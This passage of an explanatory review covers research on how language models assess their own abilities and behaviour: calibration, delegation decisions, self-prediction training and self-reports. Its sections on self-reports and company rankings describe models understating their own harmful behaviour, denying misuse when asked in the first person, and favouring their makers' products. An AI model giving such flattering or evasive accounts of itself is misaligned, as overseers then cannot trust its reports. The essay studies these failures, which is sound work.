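Kaddour and colleagues also checked for self-preference on 25 tasks. GPT gave its own fixes a 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%. Both models rated GPT's fixes higher, probably correctly, since GPT solved more of the 100 tasks. This is a simpler explanation than the paper's, which is that GPT showed self-preference and Gemini the reverse. The own-model premium, the measure used earlier for product descriptions, is only two points (an average of 73% for a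 model's own fixes minus 71% for the other model's). Both models overrated all the fixes by much more than that.

### Solving a question or handing it over

A model can state a forecast in percentages without having to act on it. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) instead had models read each question and choose whether to solve it or hand it to a stronger system. (This is a different team from the one that matched answers of equal quality.) On 490 maths questions, from school exercises to competition problems, every model, including members of the GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 families, chose to solve more questions than it got right in a separate test.

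Yang and colleagues describe this as consistent with overestimation. It is also consistent with perfect calibration, because the choice depends on a threshold as well as a belief. Suppose a model gives itself a 90% chance on 50 questions, 60% on 40 and 10% on the last 10, and is right about all of them. It will get 45 + 24 + 1 = 70 questions right if it tries them all. The number it should choose to solve depends on the alternative:

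| It solves a question if its chance is above | Questions it chooses | Of these, correct |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 70 |
| 50% | 90 | 69 |
| 75% | 50 | 45 |

The 75% threshold makes sense if the stronger system is right 75% of the time and free to use, and the 5% threshold if help is very expensive. The model's beliefs are the same in all three rows, but it chooses more questions than it gets right in two rows and fewer in the third.

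If a model attempts only the questions it thinks it has at least an even chance of getting right, it passes the headcount test when it answers at least half of them correctly. Before any special training, Qwen3-4B chose to attempt all 722 coding problems and got 68% right, well above that threshold.

Whether a model seems overconfident can also depend on what "can solve" means. In their main experiments, Yang and colleagues counted a maths question as solvable if the model got it right in at least one of five attempts. A model with a 30% chance on each attempt has an 83% chance of doing so. By this measure, one trained version of Qwen3-4B could solve 82% of the maths questions, while the original model got 69% right on an ordinary attempt. A model that judged its ability by this looser standard would choose more questions than it got right, even if its judgement was accurate.

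A choice rate that matches the success rate doesn't prove self-knowledge either. That trained version of Qwen3-4B chose to solve 82% of the questions, almost exactly the share it could solve. But it often picked the wrong ones, and only 79% of its decisions were correct.

To find out what a model believes, the experimenter has to fix the threshold. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2026) comes closer to this with a game in which a model can answer a question or pass it to a simulated teammate. The model first sees how the teammate does on 50 questions, so it knows roughly how good the teammate is. Across 17 models, decisions to delegate correlated with how uncertain the model's answers had been in an earlier test, but the correlation was at most about 0.5 after adjusting for signs of difficulty in the question itself. The models also relied heavily on those signs. Some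 seemed to have learned a reluctance to delegate in training. If those models chose to answer nearly everything, that would be a habit and only weak evidence of how highly they rate themselves.

### Information that models have but don't use

Training experiments can help show what a model could have worked out, because a model that quickly learns to forecast better on new kinds of task probably already had some of the information it needed.

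Yang and colleagues trained models with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct decisions about whether to solve a problem or delegate it. Qwen3-4B's score for these decisions on maths rose from 0.51 to 0.80, where 1 is perfect, while its ability to solve the problems stayed the same. When it could pass questions to a much larger model, it sent 73 of 490 and reached 80% accuracy overall, compared with 70% before the training.

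Versions trained only on maths or science also made better decisions about coding, where they had received no feedback on their results. These decisions reflected more than which problems are hard for everyone. Yang and colleagues measured how often an unrelated model solved each coding problem. After they adjusted for this, the trained models' decisions still had a correlation of 0.22 to 0.32 with their own success rates. When they adjusted for the trained models' own success rates instead, the correlation with the unrelated model's success was below 0.1.

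A model may also be able to report more about its chances of success than its stated confidence conveys. *Beyond Confidence*, which found the hard-easy effect in twelve recent models, also had the models rate how much effort a task took and how able they were to do it. These ratings usually predicted failure better than confidence did, and the effort ratings were less optimistic. Using the best rating for each model instead of confidence raised AUROC on hard tasks by 7 to 9 points on average, though this gain is somewhat inflated because the best rating was picked after seeing the results.

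*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) trained a small agent, Qwen2.5-7B, to predict at every step whether it would eventually succeed. The tasks were text-based household chores, adventure games and online shopping. Before training, the agent's stated confidence predicted success at close to chance, with an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.58. The uncertainty in its token probabilities predicted success better in all three settings, so the agent had useful information that its stated confidence didn't reflect.

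The training rewarded forecasts with a low Brier score, so an agent gets the most reward by stating the probability it believes. On recorded attempts, AUROC rose to between 0.68 and 0.85. Part of this gain came from knowing how far along the task was. On the chores and the games, a formula using only the step number and the output length did at least as well as the trained agent. Long attempts tend to fail, and an agent can learn this pattern without learning anything about itself.

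Hathidara therefore also trained the agent on live household tasks and looked at its forecasts in the first three steps, when the step number is almost no help in predicting success. The calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, but AUROC rose by only 5 to 10 points, compared with 2 for an agent trained only to state its confidence in the right format. The agent had mostly learned how often it fails. It also got better at recognising from the start which tasks it would fail, but it still struggled to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

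## What models say about themselves in general

People also ask models general questions about themselves, such as whether they are good at chemistry or would give in to a user who insists on a wrong answer. The model then has no specific task to assess and usually no record of its past conversations, so it has to answer from its weights and anything the developer states in the prompt.

Most of the text about AI in a model's training data describes earlier models, because people wrote it before the new model existed. Developers can add facts about the new model late in training, but they can't measure its final abilities until training is over.

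### How old information misleads in both directions

Suppose a model's training text describes ten earlier models that solved 40% of a certain kind of coding problem on average. A new model that has no other information about itself could sensibly estimate that it solves 40% too. If it solves 70%, it underrates itself by 30 points. Now suppose the text mostly describes large flagship models that solve 80%, and the new model is a small one that solves 50%. With the same inference, it overrates itself by 30 points.

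A more careful model would allow for progress. If success rates had been rising by 15 points a year and the text was two years old, the first model should raise its estimate from 40% to 70%. But if progress had stalled at 50%, its estimate would be 20 points too high despite the better reasoning.

All of these are errors by Benoît and colleagues' standard, but none involves self-directed bias. A model with outdated information should be about as wrong about other current models as it is about itself, so researchers can look for bias by asking it about both.

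### Nine tests of behaviour

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) made this comparison using nine behavioural evaluations, including tests of ability, demographic bias, lying under pressure and breaking rules as an agent. It covered six smaller models and three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), the latter both with and without reasoning.

Each evaluation measures how often a model does something in different situations. In the sycophancy evaluation, the situations are exam subjects, and the rate is how often the model abandons a right answer when the user pushes back. Blandfort and Pawar had each model predict its rates, then correlated the predictions with the real rates. A model that predicts the same rate for every situation scores zero, so the correlation measures a form of discrimination between situations, not whether the model rates itself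 too highly overall.

| Who predicted, and from what | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, about itself, from a description of the situation | +0.04 |
| The model, about AI agents in general, from the same description | +0.16 |
| The model, about itself, from its measured rates elsewhere | +0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, about the model, from the same rates | +0.28 |
| The model, about itself, from the exact test questions | +0.24 |
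| The model, about capable AI agents in general, from the exact questions | +0.28 |
| Nobody: the average behaviour of the other models | +0.53 |

Seeing the test questions helped, but asking about the model itself did not (the difference between +0.24 and +0.28 could be due to chance). The average of the other models' predictions about themselves did better still, at +0.35, but averaging removes noise, so that comparison is a little unfair. In a fairer comparison, each model's predictions had a correlation of +0.27 with its own behaviour and +0.25 with that of other models. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models have learned a general picture of AI assistants from text and apply it to themselves.

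This matters only where models differ. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much of a model's behaviour is specific to it with this formula:

model-specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

Here r is the correlation between the model's rates and the other models' average, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.8, the share is 44%. The share was only about 4% for which subjects a model finds hard, so a generic answer loses little there. It reached about 97% for whether agents follow a company's policies. But in those evaluations the models saw only the start of a long interaction, so they may have predicted poorly because such interactions are hard to forecast.

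On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, the frontier models' self-reports were only slightly better than the smaller models' (+0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to +0.17). A modest improvement is still possible.

### A shift in the flattering direction

Asking models about themselves rather than about AI agents in general did change the level of their answers. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, they estimated their own rate 15 points lower, or 9 points lower when they saw the exact questions. On the ability test, where a high rate is good, they estimated their own rate higher.

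Models' self-reports were 19 points too low on average, and asking about agents in general removed most of the understatement. Outdated information can't explain this result. A model could reasonably believe that it behaves better than the typical agent, especially if it has read about older and worse ones, but then its self-report should be more accurate than its answer about agents in general, and it was less accurate.

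It is less clear whether the models believed their answers. On an evaluation of misuse, they denied almost everything when asked in the first person but gave more varied and informative answers about agents in general, so they had relevant information that their self-reports did not reflect. Blandfort and Pawar also tried a list experiment, in which the respondent states only how many items on a list apply, so nobody can tell whether the embarrassing one does. This did not produce better answers, which counts against deliberate concealment. A trained habit of denying bad conduct, with no belief behind it, could explain both results.

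Some evidence of flattering self-reports is weaker because it compares different things. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) reports that 24 models rated themselves 77.5% altruistic but chose the altruistic option 65.6% of the time. The 77.5% was converted from an average rating of 5.65 on a seven-point scale. A model that mostly agrees with statements about helping others hasn't predicted how often it will choose to donate $100. The models were also choosing what to advise a friend, not what to do themselves.

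### Predicting one's own reactions

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) tests whether models can predict specific facts about their own outputs. The benchmark's nine kinds of question include whether an edit to the prompt would change the model's answer and how often its code would have a certain feature. The researchers then ran the model several times to check its predictions.

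Raw accuracy can mislead because a model whose answer changes after only 5% of edits can score 95% by always predicting no change. Zeng and colleagues therefore measure skill as the improvement over a simple rule based only on how often each outcome occurs. Current models had some skill but were far from perfect.

In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved a school maths problem whose answer was 623. Both predicted that adding a short misleading statement would not change their answer. With the statement added, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten attempts, and Gemini did so in all ten. Asking the models to predict the statement's effect drew attention to it, which may have made it seem easier to resist.

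In another, Claude Opus 4.7 gave a 92% chance that its code for a certain problem would use one of Python's built-in functions, since most programmers would use "max" there. Only one of its five solutions did. Its reasoning was a sensible account of how people usually write such code, but a poor guide to how Opus writes it. (Zeng and colleagues picked these cases to illustrate failures.)

They then used reinforcement learning to train three small open models to make such predictions. Overall skill rose for all three on problem sets excluded from training. Training on one kind of question often helped with others, but unevenly. Training on long agent conversations improved Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B on the benchmark but made Qwen3-8B worse.

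To find out whether the models had learned about themselves, Zeng and colleagues had them predict one another's behaviour. A trained Qwen model could predict Llama's behaviour better than Llama could. Self-prediction did have an advantage between Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B on one kind of question, so the training may have taught some self-knowledge. But much of the gain seems to come from a better understanding of language models in general.

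Training can also make a model's self-knowledge out of date. When Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of the models' own behaviour, the training changed that behaviour, so the models partly described how they used to behave. This problem can be small if training changes the model little. Zeng and colleagues mostly used records from before training, and updating them during training made no significant difference.

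### When admitting doubt earns nothing

A model's report can sound more confident than its belief because of how developers grade its answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. If a right answer earns one point, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a guess can raise the model's score but can't lower it.

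Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a one in four chance of guessing each of the others:

| Score for a wrong answer | Total if it always answers | Total if it says "I don't know" 40 times |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 60 |
| −1 | 40 | 60 |

With no penalty, the model that admits its ignorance looks worse by ten points. In general, if a wrong answer costs k points, a model with probability p of being right gains by answering when:

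p − (1 − p)k > 0, so p > k / (1 + k)

If wrong answers lose one point, answering is worthwhile when the model is more than 50% confident. If they lose three points, it must be more than 75% confident. In a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala recommends penalising errors and scoring expressions of uncertainty as zero.

The argument explains why a model would give an answer, but not why it would believe that answer. The model in the example could guess while only 25% sure, and it would lose nothing by saying so if the format allowed it. The argument also applies less directly to general self-descriptions, because exams with an answer key rarely ask for them. Still, a model that has learned to answer without expressing doubt may do the same when someone asks what it is good at.

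### Ranking one's own company

In *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, Dubash and Friedler (2026) had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rank the three companies for purposes such as coding, maths and science. The models placed their own company's products 0.2 positions higher than benchmark results justified, equivalent to moving up one place in one of every five rankings. OpenAI's models showed this tendency most strongly.

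These rankings could express sincere beliefs. Benchmarks don't measure everything, and a model may judge products by the standards its own developer trained it on, just as drivers can each excel by their own definition of good driving.

Outdated information could also lead a model to overrate its maker, since it may not know about rivals released after its training. But if all three companies' models had the same outdated information, they would produce the same ranking, and their errors in placing their own companies would average zero. Suppose they all ranked OpenAI first, Anthropic second and Google third when the correct order was the reverse. OpenAI's models would place their own company two positions too high, Anthropic's would be right, and Google's would place theirs two too low. Dubash and Friedler found self-promotion at all three companies, so the models must have had different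 information, different standards or a tendency to promote their makers. A developer could cause the difference in information by teaching its model mostly about its own products.

Training may also have rewarded favourable answers about the company, in which case the ranking may not reflect a belief. Giving every model the same up-to-date results would show how much of the effect comes from missing information. Telling a model that a rival made it would help detect promotion of the company, since *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* found that models' product ratings shifted with the identity they were given.

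A related experiment put relevant information in the prompt, so that gaps in the models' knowledge would matter less. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) had 21 models discuss 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were more favourable towards their own company than comparisons with other companies and models would predict. The study found no such evidence for models from Alibaba, Meta or Google. The largest effect, for xAI, was 0.15 on a scale where 1 would mean that a model always defended its own company and never defended any other.

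Finke and Casper do not establish whether developers intended this lean. In its published constitution, Anthropic tells Claude not to privilege the company's interests, so the lean may be accidental in that case at least. It also does not appear in every setting. In *Value Leakage* (2026), GPT-5.5's estimate of the chance that language models will lead to human-level general AI by 2035 did not change when a post carried an OpenAI tag, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimate fell by about 4% when the tag was Google's.

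### Elga's argument for lowering one's self-rating

A reasoner that learns that others like it overrate themselves has new evidence about itself. The philosopher Elga (2003) argues in *On overrating oneself... and knowing it* that people in this position should lower their self-ratings, because nobody should hold beliefs that go against what they reasonably think their evidence supports.

Elga's example of a violation is his friend Daria, who agrees that studies provide strong evidence against astrology and that she has nothing comparable in its favour, yet believes in it as firmly as before because it makes her happy. Someone seems to be doing the same thing if they accept that people overrate themselves and have no reason to think they are an exception, but keep the same self-rating.

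Elga considers three excuses. The first is that the evidence is only statistical. But a pilot who learns that altimeters tend to read too high should lower their estimate of the plane's altitude, even if nobody has tested that altimeter. The second is that people rate themselves by different standards. Elga accepts that this explains some of the results, but people also overestimate how fast they will recover from illness, where the standard is fixed. The third is that the studies tested other kinds of people. Elga replies that the pattern appears in many groups, including college professors, 94% of whom rate their own work as above average.

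Benoît and Dubra's work suggests a fourth, stronger reply. The 94% of professors may only appear overconfident, like the 60% of imaginary drivers who rank themselves above average. A driver who learns of the 60% figure has no reason to change their mind. Elga's argument therefore needs evidence that people's beliefs are too high on average, such as a failed average test.

The right correction also depends on the kind of error. Egan and Elga (2005), in *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, distinguish a faculty whose judgments are poorly correlated with the truth from one that tends to be wrong. A forecaster's predictions deserve no weight if they are random, but if they are usually wrong, they are evidence for the opposite. Ratings that are too high by a steady amount should be neither ignored nor reversed, because they are still informative once the excess is subtracted.

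Elga admits that he could not keep his self-rating down. He lowered it while thinking about the research, but it went back up as soon as he returned to ordinary life. He considers this less unreasonable than Daria's attitude, because he corrects the error whenever someone points it out.

### A model that can cite the evidence

Current models can summarise research showing that models are overconfident. Suppose one of them would give itself a 90% chance of succeeding at a task, and knows that models which state 90% on such tasks succeed 70% of the time. If it has no reason to think it differs from those models, Elga's norm requires it to say 70%.

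However, that research describes earlier models, so it may be out of date. If the new model assigns a 50% chance that better training has removed the excess, its estimate should be 80%. A model like Claude Opus 4.6, which was underconfident in one recent test, would become less accurate if it lowered its ratings just because other models overrate themselves. By this argument, a model should correct for its best estimate of its own bias, preferably based on its own record, though only some of the models that Barkan and colleagues tested learned from theirs.

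A model that has already lowered its rating to 70% shouldn't lower it again because of this research, which concerned uncorrected ratings. In *Second Guessing*, Roush develops a general framework for revising beliefs in light of one's own reliability, including when to stop revising.

A model also does not necessarily have to give up every conclusion that it has general reason to doubt. In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, Agolli (2026) imagines an agent with 1,000 conclusions that a reliable evaluator has warned against. Of these, 100 rest on sound reasoning and 900 do not. The agent has an internal signal that is present for 95 of the sound conclusions and 45 of the unsound ones. If it gains one point for each sound conclusion it keeps and loses one for each unsound conclusion it keeps, dropping everything scores 0, keeping everything scores −800, and keeping only the conclusions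 with the signal scores 50.

In this example, the warning justifies an average of only 10% confidence in a conclusion, but the signal raises that to 95/140, or 68%. The example does not show that current models have such a signal. Agolli notes that researchers have found internal signs of whether a model's answer is correct, but have not measured signs of whether its reasoning was sound.

Researchers could test whether a model follows Elga's norm by asking it to estimate its chance of success before and after showing it the evidence on overconfidence. A model that accepts that the evidence applies to it but gives the same estimate resembles Daria. A model that lowers its estimate only when the evidence is in the prompt resembles Elga. Most conversations start without that evidence, so this model will usually not make the correction. The test should also include a decision, such as whether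 to accept a contract that pays only for success, because a model may have learned to state a lower number without acting on it.
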